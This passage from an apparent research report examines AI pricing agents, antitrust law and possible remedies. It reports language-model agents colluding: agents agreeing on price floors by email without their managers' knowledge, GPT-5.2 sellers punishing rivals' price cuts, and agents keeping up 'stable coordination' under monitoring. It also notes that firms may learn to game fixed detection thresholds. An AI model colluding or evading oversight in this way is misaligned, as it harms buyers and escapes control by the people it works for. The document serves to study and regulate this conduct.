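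In a letter to three US senators, Delta (2025) said the software advises its analysts, who oversee and adjust the recommendations. Delta's fares, which it files publicly several times a day, depend partly on competitors' offers. By July 2025 the airline was using AI on about 3% of its domestic routes, according to The Points Guy. Human control may shrink as the software spreads. Leff (2026) reports in *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs* that the airline wants machines to take over many slow human decisions, including some on pricing, and that its chief executive expects AI to raise profits by 50%.

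That forecast includes cost savings, so it does not show how much fares would rise. *AI is coming for the cheap seats on busy flight routes* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that AI pricing mostly means higher fares on busy routes, with possible cuts on quiet ones. Better demand forecasts would have this effect even without collusion. Fetcherr says its customers cut prices more often than they raise them, but as a vendor it has an interest in saying so. Airways' *FTC Demands Pricing Data From Delta, United and JetBlue* reports that in October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Delta and eight other companies to explain how they use personal data in pricing. That inquiry concerns charging different customers different prices, not collusion between sellers.

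Anthropic's Project Vend came closer to the experiments, because it let the language model Claude set prices in a small real shop. But it involved only one shop, so it could not show how several agents would compete. In September 2026, Anthropic released templates for shopping and merchant agents. According to Bichler and colleagues, the merchant agents can connect to a shop's stock and pricing systems and prepare price changes for a person to approve.

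| System | Language model? | Who decides the price? | Uses competing prices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues' agents | Yes | The agent | Yes |
| Xianyu | Yes | The seller | Yes, from similar listings |
| Fetcherr at Delta | No | Analysts, with advice from the software | Yes |
| Project Vend | Yes | The agent | Unclear |
| Anthropic's merchant template | Yes | A person approves changes | Depends on the merchant's set-up |

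In January 2026 Keppo and colleagues wrote that language-model pricing was too recent to have produced public data at scale. The examples known since then do not change that. None is a market where competing firms are known to let language models set prices without approval, which is what the experiments simulate.

### What older pricing software did

Field studies of older software show that automated pricing can affect competition in real markets. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in pricing behaviour that suggested a station had adopted it.

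Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't. For example, a manager might buy it because local competition is already weakening. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted stations' adoption from adoption decisions made at their brand's headquarters. Those decisions are less likely to depend on conditions at any one station.

In the 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. Where a station had exactly one rival, margins did not change if only one of the two adopted, but rose by 28% if both did. The percentage increase in the price is much smaller. If a litre sells for 1.50 with a margin of 0.10, a 28% increase in the margin adds about 2% to the price.

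This pattern is good evidence that the software weakened competition, because software that was only better at estimating demand should also have raised margins at stations with no rival. But the study does not show how the stations kept their margins high. They might have punished price cuts, or their software might have behaved alike in some other way. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary of the research, also discusses the possibility that a common supplier coordinates its customers.

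On Amazon, automation lowered prices at first. Musolff (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, compared prices before and after sellers started using repricing tools. Sellers that adopted a tool cut their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. But the companies that make these tools developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to get rivals to raise theirs, and Musolff found that rivals did raise their prices in response.

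Resetting can work even if the rival's software has no plan to collude. Suppose two sellers have undercut each other down to 10.00, and one resets its price to 15.00. If the other follows a rule to stay one cent below its rival, it raises its price to 14.99. Both then earn more until undercutting brings the price back down. The anchor-and-harvest cycles that Bichler and colleagues observed in language models work in much the same way.

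Language models may also lower prices at first. When Bichler and colleagues put an agent that worked from summaries in two-seller markets against four older types of learning software, it earned 71–72% of the combined profit, mostly by undercutting. So a firm could have good reason to adopt such an agent while its rivals still use slower software. Prices might rise only later, if the rivals adopt agents that respond to one another.

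Other Amazon data point to lower prices in some categories. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) used nearly 2,400 product searches, repeated over time. According to Knowledge at Wharton, prices fell in categories where algorithmic pricing was widespread and shoppers considered few options. Amazon sellers also bid for advertising, and one possible explanation is that their software bids less, which lowers their costs and therefore their prices.

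None of these studies can show whether language models collude. The German software spread five years before ChatGPT appeared, and many Amazon repricers follow fixed rules. The researchers also could not copy the market and force a price cut, as Tran and Yu did. The evidence also doesn't rule out collusion by language models, because a fixed rule and an agent that writes its own plans may respond quite differently to the same rival.

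### People, rules and language models in one market

*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study that allows a more direct comparison. Participants built pricing algorithms on a dashboard like those of commercial repricers. Each participant chose an opening price and two rules, one for periods after winning the sale and one for periods after losing it. Two algorithms then competed for 50 periods. The sellers had no costs and could charge any whole number from 2 to 10, and the one with the lower price made the sale.

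Hillenbrand and colleagues then added features that real repricers offer, such as a warning about price wars, advice from a language model, and a menu of ready-made rules. Most of these features raised prices, mainly because people chose higher opening prices and more cooperative rules. Prices were highest when the menu included tit-for-tat, and advice from a language model did not raise them further.

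When language models built the pricing rules themselves, reasoning models reached substantially higher prices than people did, often by choosing tit-for-tat. Models without reasoning more often chose to undercut and reached low prices. A firm that never lets a language model set prices directly could still have the same effect on its rivals if it asked one to write a rule once and then ran that rule on ordinary software.

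### What a field test would measure

Firms rarely switch all their prices to new software at once. Fetcherr's *Commercial Decisions, Optimized as One* describes a rollout that begins with one part of the business and expands after A/B tests, which compare the new system with the old. If researchers had the adoption dates, they could compare prices before and after those dates in markets where no seller, one seller or every seller had adopted the software. This comparison could mislead if firms started where they expected prices to rise anyway. Choosing the starting order at random would solve this problem.

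A change of model version could help show whether a model affects real prices. When a provider retires a model, every firm that uses it has to switch, whatever is happening in its own market. If prices then changed at those firms but not at similar firms using other models, the switch would be the likely cause. Researchers would need to know which version set each price and whether the firm changed its instructions to the model at the same time.

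These comparisons could help distinguish three reasons for a price change, but a planned price cut would give the most direct evidence of punishment.

| | Agents punish price cuts | Agents price high by default | Agents forecast demand better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price where the adopter has no rival | Little change | Probably rises | Rises or falls |
| Price where one of two rivals adopts | Little change | Probably rises | Rises or falls |
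| Response when a rival cuts its price | More than current profit justifies | Little or none | About what current profit justifies |

The German margins fit the first column in the first two rows, but nobody has run the third row's test at those stations. Bramante's doctoral thesis shows that such a test is feasible. Bramante built a repricing program and ran it against commercial repricers on an online marketplace. The commercial programs were often less sophisticated than expected, though even simple ones could behave collusively under some conditions.

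To test language models, a cooperating seller could cut the prices of randomly chosen products for one day and leave the prices of similar products unchanged. In the earlier example, where one of two sellers at 1.81 cuts its price by 0.18, a short-sighted rival cuts its own by 0.08 and a matching rival by 0.18. About 60 products in each group would usually be enough to tell these responses apart if the rival's prices also vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.20 and the products' prices move independently.

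In a real market, researchers would have to use sales data to estimate how far a short-sighted rival would follow a price cut. They would also need to know that a language model set the rival's price, since a simple price-matching rule would pass the same test. A second cut lasting a week would show whether the rival keeps matching, which the one-period tests of GPT-5.2 could not show.

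## When is a firm liable for prices its agent chose?

If a field test showed that a firm's agent matches rivals' price cuts and so deters them, many economists would conclude that the agent colludes, but the firm would usually not be liable. The main cartel laws in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom prohibit agreements between competitors, and an agent that only reacts to a rival's posted prices has not made an agreement.

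### The agreement requirement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. US courts take this to require an agreement, though it need not be written or spoken. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about hotel-pricing software, the Third Circuit federal appeals court described the agreement as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Firms that watch each other and independently charge similar prices have no such commitment. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025) confirms that even deliberate parallel pricing does not violate Section 1.

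Cartels rarely leave a signed contract, so plaintiffs can rely on parallel conduct combined with "plus factors" to show an agreement. The Third Circuit lists three: a motive to fix prices, conduct that would make no sense for a firm in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances.

Article 101 of the EU treaty also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. UK law has a very similar rule. The EU's Court of Justice still allows a firm to adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or are likely to do. It accepts parallel prices alone as proof of a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

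Conduct can therefore be collusion under the legal definition but not the economic one, or the reverse. "Prices are fixed when they are agreed upon", as the Third Circuit puts it, quoting a 1942 Supreme Court decision, so an agreement is illegal even if the firms break it. Neves and Bussmann's agents agreed to raise prices but earned less than they would have under competition. Managers who made the same agreement would be fixing prices. Two firms whose GPT-5.2 agents matched each other's price cuts without communicating, and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, would probably not have broken cartel law.

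| Situation | Is there an agreement between the firms? | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Managers agree on prices and their agents carry out the plan | Yes | Illegal, and a crime in the US |
| Rivals use one vendor that pools their confidential data | Possibly, if each knew and accepted how the vendor would use the data | US claims can go forward if the complaint is detailed enough |
| Agents agree on prices by message without their managers' knowledge | Unsettled in the US | Greater risk of liability in the EU |
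| Separate agents reach high prices with no contact | No | Generally lawful |

### Managers who agree first

Existing law already covers the first situation. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's US marketplace, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with competitors, with whom he had agreed to use pricing software to coordinate prices. The UK competition authority fined another poster seller, Trod, in 2016 for a similar agreement. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* notes that the Topkins case ended in a plea deal, and that US courts have yet to test how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms.

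A language model would make such a cartel easier to run, because each manager could write the agreed price into a prompt. Managers could also reach an agreement without setting a price. If they knowingly hired one consultant to maximise their combined profit, much as in Tian's experiment with two sellers, they would find it hard to claim that they had priced independently.

### One vendor, several competitors

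Lawyers call an arrangement through a shared supplier a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The supplier is the hub, the competitors are the spokes, and an agreement among them is the rim. Without that agreement, each firm has only its own contract with the supplier.

Both appeals court decisions concern hotel-pricing software from Cendyn. The software recommends room rates at least daily and can post them automatically. According to both complaints, hotels accept about 90% of its recommendations.

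In *Gibson*, guests sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. On appeal they dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other, leaving only a claim about each hotel's separate licence for Cendyn's pricing software. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in August 2025. It compared the software to a market research firm that several hotels hire. Those hotels would all learn the same things about their customers, but each would still want to win business from the others.

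That comparison doesn't fit every pricing agent, because an agent, unlike a research report, may match a hotel's rate cut at once. A hotel that expects this has less reason to cut. The Ninth Circuit also said in footnotes that its analysis might change if a vendor shared hotels' confidential information, and that it was not deciding whether a firm restrains trade by letting a third party make binding pricing decisions. A firm that lets a vendor's agent set prices without approval could raise that undecided question.

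In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, guests sued six casino-hotels in Atlantic City. They alleged that the hotels' pricing software combined each hotel's current, non-public prices and occupancy with its rivals' data, and that every hotel knew this. They also alleged that the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 but charged 25% more, which would mean about 19% more room revenue. This looked suspicious because casino-hotels had traditionally kept rooms cheap to attract gamblers. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit let the case proceed. At this stage a court has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so it did not decide whether the hotels had colluded.

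Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see a potential conflict between the Third Circuit's decision and the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Gibson*, which the Supreme Court might have to settle. The Court had declined to hear *Gibson* in April 2026. Holland & Knight (2026) reconcile the decisions by asking whether the plaintiffs allege that competitors pooled sensitive, non-public data. That seems the better reading, because the Ninth Circuit expressly said that its plaintiffs had not alleged this. The American Antitrust Institute nevertheless warned, in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, that *Gibson* would exempt competitors' use of shared pricing software from antitrust scrutiny.

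One part of the Third Circuit's reasoning would be weaker in a case about language-model agents. The court said that high room rates could last only if each hotel knew the others would not undercut it, and that "we can think of no other explanation" than collusion. Experiments with language models suggest two other explanations. Agents can price high by default, or they can match price cuts without any contact between their owners. Alleged data pooling would therefore matter more in such a case than the prices themselves.

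The settlement with RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, also focuses on data. The Justice Department and several states sued the company in August 2024 (Justice Department, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc.*). Under the settlement, RealPage may not use non-public data from competing properties when it recommends a rent, with limited exceptions, and it may train its models only on data that is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases (Justice Department, 2025). MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval on 18 May, although its summary calls the approval preliminary. By July, a judge had also entered a final consent judgment against the landlord LivCor, according to *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (Mealey's, 2026).

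These data rules would not have stopped the high prices in most of the language-model experiments, because the agents saw only their own results and their rivals' posted prices, which are public in many markets.

Newer lawsuits also allege data sharing. Consumers have accused fuel retailers, including BP and Marathon, of handing confidential data and pricing decisions to one vendor, as Law360's *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices* reports. Ticket buyers have accused major US airlines of sharing proprietary pricing information through a common data hub, according to Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange*.

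### California's and New York's statutes

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more firms use and that draws on competitor data to influence prices. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) reports that legislators dropped a plan to ban algorithms that rely on competitors' non-public data. The final law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing another firm to adopt the algorithm's prices.

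Suppose two shops use the same language model, and each puts the other's public prices in its prompt. The definition in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16729* might cover the model, because it isn't limited to confidential data. It is less clear whether the shared "method" is the model or the whole agent, including each shop's own instructions. Either way, the shops would be liable under this law only if there was also an agreement or coercion. A model provider could count as a distributor, because the law's definition of distribution includes access by subscription.

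The law also makes it easier to start a case. Plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, but those facts don't have to tend to rule out independent action. Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* contrasts this with a stricter federal standard. The difference may be smaller in the Third Circuit, which also requires only a plausible agreement. A companion law raises the maximum criminal fine for companies to $6 million and adds civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to Alston & Bird (2025).

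New York's law goes further but covers only residential rents. It took effect on 15 December 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025). A landlord makes an "unlawful agreement" by knowingly or with reckless disregard setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function" (FindLaw, *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units*). Plaintiffs therefore don't have to prove separately that the landlords agreed with each other.

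The coordinating function involves collecting rental data from two or more owners or managers, processing it, and recommending rents or other terms. A shared service that does this with a language model would fall within the law. An agent that a landlord runs alone, using public listings, is a harder case, because reading those listings might count as collecting data from other owners.

### Agents that make their own agreements

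In the Vending-Bench Arena, agents agreed on minimum prices by email. If two employees had done this for competing firms, the firms would have been liable. When agents make the agreement, there may be no one at either firm who knew about it.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors state that a firm cannot escape liability on the grounds that an algorithm set its prices. They compare the algorithm to an employee or outside consultant working under the firm's direction or control. This approach would make it hard for a firm to deny responsibility for a price floor that its agent negotiated, but it does not turn parallel pricing into an agreement.

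The US position is less settled. The Justice Department's main statement on the subject is *Old Crime, New Code*, a May 2026 speech by Glad, who leads the department's criminal antitrust enforcement. Glad says that when someone uses an autonomous agent to coordinate with competitors or their agents, intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system".

That answer covers an executive who sends an agent to arrange a cartel, but it is less helpful for one who told an agent to maximise profit and never learned that it was emailing competitors. A US court could treat the agent's agreement as the firm's own, as it does with employees, or it could require that a person knowingly joined in. The first approach would protect buyers better, but the second fits more naturally with the "meeting of minds" that US courts look for.

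Glad also discusses a case in which the firms' agents send no messages. Two competitors give confidential data to the same model, and each understands that its data will shape the prices the other receives. He argues that the model could then be the hub of a conspiracy, because most AI providers train on users' inputs by default. Whether a provider trains on a given firm's data depends on the contract, since business terms often exclude customer data from training. Using the same model is not enough, because each firm must also know how its rival will benefit from the data.

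Glad said he was neither making legal doctrine nor previewing a charging theory. His speech cited *Cornish-Adebiyi* as a dismissed case, but the Third Circuit reversed that dismissal ten weeks later.

### What prompts and logs can prove

An agent's instructions and plans are usually written down, while a manager's reasons for setting a price may never be. Glad notes that pricing assistants log every query and timestamp every changed setting. Engineers, data scientists and account managers may also know how the system works, and any of them could report it. The Justice Department paid its first antitrust whistleblower reward, $1 million, in a case about online used-car auctions.

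A firm that writes "avoid price wars" in its agent's prompt expresses a wish that most sellers have, and the words alone do not show that any rival agreed. In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, the Third Circuit counted similar words as support for its inference of collusion, but in that case Cendyn, a supplier the competitors shared, had allegedly led discussions with industry executives, including staff from the defendant hotels, about maximising profit "while avoiding price wars".

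The prompt would be more damaging if several competitors added the same sentence after meeting the same consultant, because it would look like part of a common plan. An instruction to hold a price "as discussed" with a rival would be even worse.

Jain and Kiran want regulators to clarify when similar prompts create a liability risk. Similarity alone would be a poor test, because firms may copy the same template or ask the same model to write their instructions. The experiments with different instructions also showed that a prompt's wording is a poor guide to prices.

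No employee wrote the agent's notes, so a plan in them to match a rival's price cut can be evidence of the manager's intent only if the manager read it or asked for it. The plan is evidence of what the agent may do, though agents do not always follow their plans.

A firm that never read its agent's logs would not usually need to plead ignorance if the agent only reacted to posted prices, because there was no agreement to know about. The firm's knowledge matters when agents exchange messages or a vendor pools data. Glad says that intent depends on "what you knew and what you did with what you knew". Honest ignorance could therefore be a defense, but not for a manager who suspects a cartel and avoids looking, because US criminal law can treat deliberate blindness as knowledge. New York's "reckless disregard" standard is easier to meet and could also apply to a landlord who ignored an obvious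 risk.

Two EU judgments from 2016 deal with similar facts. In one, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The Court of Justice held that sending the message did not by itself prove that the agencies knew about the cap, but that those that did know could be presumed to have joined in unless they distanced themselves, for example by objecting to the cap or reporting it. In the other, the court held that a firm can be liable for an outside contractor's collusion if it could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and accepted the risk. Under a similar rule, a firm that gave its agent an email account and told it to do whatever it takes to make money might have trouble arguing that it could not have foreseen collusion.

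Fish and colleagues describe a more sympathetic case, in which a merchant who wants to obey the law relies on ChatGPT's assurance that it would not collude, and prices rise. The saved conversation is evidence of good faith, though under current law the merchant would probably not need it if the agent had no contact with competitors. The conversation would be less useful if the merchant later found messages about a price floor and kept using the agent.

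Glad warns that neither "The model did it" nor "Legal signed off" amounts to compliance, because the government has to prove only that the conduct was intentional, not that the defendant knew it was a crime. Under the department's November 2024 guidance, prosecutors consider whether companies assess the antitrust risks of their AI tools. If liability depends on knowledge, though, firms have a reason to keep fewer logs and avoid reading them. A duty to monitor would reduce that incentive, because a firm could then be liable for failing to check.

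### Should the law reach high prices without an agreement?

In 2017 the OECD, which advises governments on competition policy, asked whether algorithms required a new concept of agreement. Courts focus on communication between managers partly because they cannot see the managers' strategies, but a pricing program's strategy can be tested by giving it different market histories and recording its prices. Harrington therefore proposed in 2018 to prohibit pricing algorithms with certain collusive properties, such as rewarding a rival for high prices and punishing it for low ones, even when the firms had no contact.

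In Tran and Yu's tests, two GPT-5.2 sellers that had never exchanged a message defended high prices against every forced price cut. Current law treats them the same as sellers that compete. But two agents that discuss a cartel and then undercut each other could expose their owners to prosecution.

The best-known argument against punishing unilateral pricing comes from Donald Turner, a law professor who later led the Justice Department's antitrust division. He argued in 1962 that a seller in a concentrated market can't sensibly ignore its rivals' likely reactions, and that a court could not order it to do so without in effect regulating its prices. The second point is weaker when software sets the prices, because a court could order a firm to change its agent's instructions and then test the result. In one GPT-5.2 market, changing the goal was enough to stop the agents from fully matching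 price cuts.

Deciding what to prohibit would still be difficult. Take the earlier example in which both sellers charge 1.81 and one cuts its price to 1.63. A rival that cares only about current profit would charge 1.73, while another might match the cut. A rule against punishing price cuts would forbid matching, which is the lower price. Buyers would pay more in that period, and the rule would be adopted in the hope that sellers would cut prices more often if rivals could not match them. Many shops match competitors' prices for ordinary reasons, and a court would have to distinguish them from sellers defending a cartel-like price.

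Harrington's rule would also miss some of the harm. Agents that price high by default do not punish anyone, yet buyers pay more than they would under competition. A ban on high prices themselves would cover these agents, but enforcing it would require estimating the competitive price in every market, and it could penalise firms with better products or rising costs.

US law already provides a middle course in Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and does not always require an agreement. In 1984 a federal appeals court limited the Commission's power under Section 5 in a case about fuel-additive makers, whose practices made it easier to keep prices alike. Without an agreement, the court required evidence such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent business reason. Instructing an agent to punish every price cut until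 rivals stop cutting prices might provide that evidence, but instructing it to "maximise long-run profit" would not.

The US antitrust agencies are also rewriting their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), antitrust experts ask the agencies to clarify their view of pricing software that uses several rivals' non-public data. An answer would help in cases where rivals share a vendor, but guidelines can't extend the Sherman Act to separate agents that never communicate.

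For those agents, lawmakers could make liability depend on notice. A merchant who relied on ChatGPT's assurance would not be liable for the first months of high prices, but would become liable by continuing to use the agent unchanged after a regulator showed that it punishes price cuts. The UK authority can already investigate a whole market and order changes even if no firm has broken the law.

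## What keeps prices competitive when agents set them?

An authority that can order a firm to change its pricing agent still has to know which changes would lower prices. Researchers have proposed remedies that firms, market operators, platforms and regulators could use, but have tested only some of them on language models. Some remedies work only against enforced collusion, in which agents punish price cuts, or only against agents that set high prices by default.

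| Remedy | Who would apply it | Tested on | Works against |
|---|---|---|---|
| New goal, data or wording | The firm | Language models | Depends on the change |
| Antitrust warning in the prompt | The firm | Language models | Neither reliably |
| Penalty that grows with the overcharge | A regulator | Language models | Both, if the agent learns from its profit |
| Published rules with sanctions | A market operator | Language models | Market division, whatever its cause |
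| Steering buyers to cheaper sellers | A platform | Q-learners | Both in theory, if the rule rewards past price cuts |
| Audit of past prices | A regulator | Q-learners | Both |
| Certification before use | A regulator | Nothing yet | Depends on the tests |

### Changing the agent

The easiest remedy is to change the agent itself. A current-period goal stopped GPT-5.2 from fully matching price cuts, but it did little to lower the prices of most of the small open models that priced high by default. Summaries of past results lowered the prices of Gemini 3 Flash agents. They could help with both problems because they leave out the rival's reactions and show which prices earned the most.

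Firms have more reason to adopt summaries than to adopt a current-period goal. The interests of firms and buyers can also conflict over which model to use. When Hillenbrand and colleagues had language models write pricing rules, GLM-5 with reasoning reached higher prices than any other model or any group of people. A firm that picked its model by profit in a similar trial could easily choose GLM-5.

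### A warning, a penalty and a third seller

Garra tested three measures on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers, with seven runs for each of the two instruction texts. Both sellers in a market always faced the same measure.

The warning told agents that an antitrust regulator monitored the market and that sustained high prices "may trigger intervention or penalties", but no penalty ever followed.

With the penalty, the agents heard nothing about a regulator, but the program subtracted an expected fine from the profit they saw. The fine was the probability of detection multiplied by the firm's accumulated overcharge $X_t$:

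$$X_t=0.9\,X_{t-1}+0.15\,\max(0,\,p_t-p^N)\,q_t$$

The probability of detection started at 2% and rose when the 25-period average of the price index passed 0.2. Price increases raised the probability further. Garra took the idea from a model by Harrington in which damages that grow with the overcharge lower a cartel's long-run price, while fixed fines do not.

The third measure added a seller, a simple program that drew a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 each period. This lowered the competitive price for the other two sellers to 1.39 and their joint monopoly price to 1.56.

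The profits below come from the demand formula, assuming both agents charged the average price. The penalty row subtracts the average fine.

| Measure | Price, profit text | Price index | Profit per seller | Price, undercutting text | Price index | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.57 | 31.2 | 1.398 | −0.17 | 19.0 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 0.24 | 26.6 | 1.453 | −0.04 | 21.4 |
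| Penalty | 1.508 | 0.08 | 22.6 | 1.432 | −0.09 | 20.2 |
| Third seller | 1.325 | −0.37 | 12.4 | 1.290 | −0.57 | 11.4 |

With the profit text, the warning more than halved the price index, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. The penalty reduced that number to three. Some agents still wrote about "stable coordination", but now at prices around 1.47, the competitive price.

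The penalty made the monopoly price unprofitable but left some incentive to collude. Two sellers that both charge 1.925 would keep only 17.4 each after the fine, but at about 1.65 they would keep 26.9, well above the competitive profit of 22.3. Garra's agents did not find that price, but a more capable model might. The penalty also requires a regulator that knows the competitive price, and it takes effect at once, whereas real fines can take years. An agent that learns from its profit should respond to the penalty whether it prices high by default or to avoid a price war, but an agent that always charges twice its cost would not.

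Adding a third seller had the largest effect, and every run ended below the new competitive price. This seller cannot join a high-price arrangement or take part in a price war. But adding a competitor also lowers prices simply by increasing competition, and regulators can rarely add one.

Garra did not test whether a single firm would gain from any of these measures. If one firm adds the warning and its price falls from 1.730 to 1.582, it earns 33.4, more than before, as long as its rival does not react, but only 26.6 if the rival follows. Garra's sellers usually ended close to each other's price, so the rival would probably follow, and the firm would lose by adding the warning. No firm would choose to face the penalty or bring in a new competitor.

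These results come from one model, and Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, found that the best intervention differed by model.

### Published rules with sanctions

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a written ban on collusion with a system that enforces its rules, using the two-product Cournot market with unequal costs. In three pairs of firms, both firms used the same model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash). In the other three, the firms used models from different vendors. Each pair had 15 runs under each condition, for 90 runs per condition.

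In the first condition, the firms faced no rules. In another, every prompt prohibited coordinating or restricting output and "specialising on specific products while ceding others to competitors". Each prompt also warned that the firms' decisions might be monitored.

In the last condition, a program checked the firms' outputs after each round. It looked for four signs of collusion: firms changing output together, firms' outputs staying close to each other for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. A published rulebook determined what happened next:

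1. A firm that triggers the checks receives a warning, which costs it nothing.
2. If the problem continues, the firm pays a fine of 35% of its profit for the round, rising to 75% and then 100%. The minimum fine is 200.
3. If coordination persists, the program can suspend the firm, for example for five rounds, during which it produces nothing.
4. A fined firm that spreads its output again for two rounds earns a credit, which lowers its fine by one level. Warnings and suspensions expire after a set time.

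The program could take only the steps in the rulebook, and it logged each one. In every round, it sent each firm its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover, such as "diversify across commodities".

| | No rules | Written ban | Rules with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with "severe" collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
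| Share of a firm's output in its main product (64% under competition) | 78% | 78% | 65% |
| Combined profit per run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

(The output shares are calculated from the average specialisation scores.)

The sanctions lowered the average score for all six pairs, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Pairs with models from different vendors started with slightly higher scores than the others, so mixing vendors did not protect against collusion. The written ban lowered the score for two Grok firms from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for two GPT-5 Mini firms from 2.93 to 3.60.

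Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that a ban fails under pressure to make profit if breaking it costs nothing. Their ban also told each firm to maximise its own profit, and a firm with one cheaper product has an ordinary reason to specialise in it. For sanctions to deter collusion, they require that

$$p\,S\ge\pi_C-\pi_N$$

where $p$ is the probability of a sanction, $S$ is its cost, and $\pi_C$ and $\pi_N$ are the profits from collusion and competition. In this market, a perfect division of the products earns each firm 1,800 per round, compared with 1,444 under competition. The lowest fine would take 630 of that 1,800, so dividing the market stops paying if the firm expects a fine in more than 56% of rounds. At the highest fine, 20% is enough.

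The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions across 81 of the 90 markets. The first sanction took effect around round 5 on average. Firms seem to have changed their behavior after sanctions rather than complying from the start.

The fines may not explain the whole effect. Firms under sanctions also received regular feedback and specific advice, which the written ban did not provide. A condition with the same notices but no fines would show how much the fines themselves mattered. The firms without rules also seem to have earned less than they would have by competing, so there was no collusive profit for fines to remove.

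It is also unclear whether buyers benefited, because the collusion score does not measure prices. If each firm makes 30 units of both products, the price is the monopoly price of 70. Each firm then earns 1,500, more than under competition, but the score is 0. The check for similar outputs might catch these firms, but it could also flag two honest competitors with equal costs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds.

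### Platforms that steer buyers to cheaper sellers

An online marketplace decides which offers buyers see. Amazon's "buy box", for example, features one seller of a product, and that seller may receive 80% or more of the sales. In *Platform Design when Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020) propose using this power to reward low prices. Under their simpler rule, the platform shows buyers only a fixed number of the cheapest sellers.

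This makes undercutting more rewarding but gives buyers less variety. The table shows the effect of the rule in the two-seller logit market when the platform displays only the cheaper seller. Buyers' surplus, calculated for 100 potential buyers, is what their purchases are worth to them minus what they pay.

| | Price, both shown | Buyers' surplus | Price, one shown | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
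| Sellers compete | 1.47 | 71.5 | 1.00 | 100.5 |
| Sellers collude fully | 1.92 | 32.7 | 1.80 | 29.3 |

If the sellers compete, they cut their prices to cost, and buyers gain 40%. If they keep colluding, buyers lose 10%, because the lower price does not make up for the missing product. The rule makes collusion somewhat harder to sustain, raising the critical discount factor from 0.39 to 0.50, but patient sellers' discount factors would still be far above 0.50.

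Under the stronger rule, a seller that cuts its price keeps its extra exposure in later periods, as long as it does not raise its price again and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. Suppose two sellers charge 1.81 and the platform shows one of them at random, so that each earns 27.6 on average. If one seller cuts its price to 1.63, the platform shows only that seller, which then earns 51.3 per period. If the margin is 0.10, a rival that matches the cut regains no exposure and has to charge less than 1.53 to do so. GPT-5.2 defended its prices by matching cuts, which would no longer punish the seller that cut.

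Johnson and colleagues tested both rules on Q-learners. The simpler rule lowered prices, but not always by enough to make up for the variety buyers lost. The stronger rule lowered them much further and in some markets raised buyers' surplus by more than 75%. In the published version, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) add that such gains may require a platform to treat sellers unequally based on their past behaviour.

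No one seems to have tested either rule with language models. In Bichler and colleagues' market for identical goods, all buyers already went to the cheaper seller, but Gemini agents with the full price record still charged close to the maximum. The simpler rule might therefore not be enough. Steering should correct an agent's high-price default once a rival charges less, because the agent then loses its sales. But if two agents share the same default, the platform has no cheaper seller to show.

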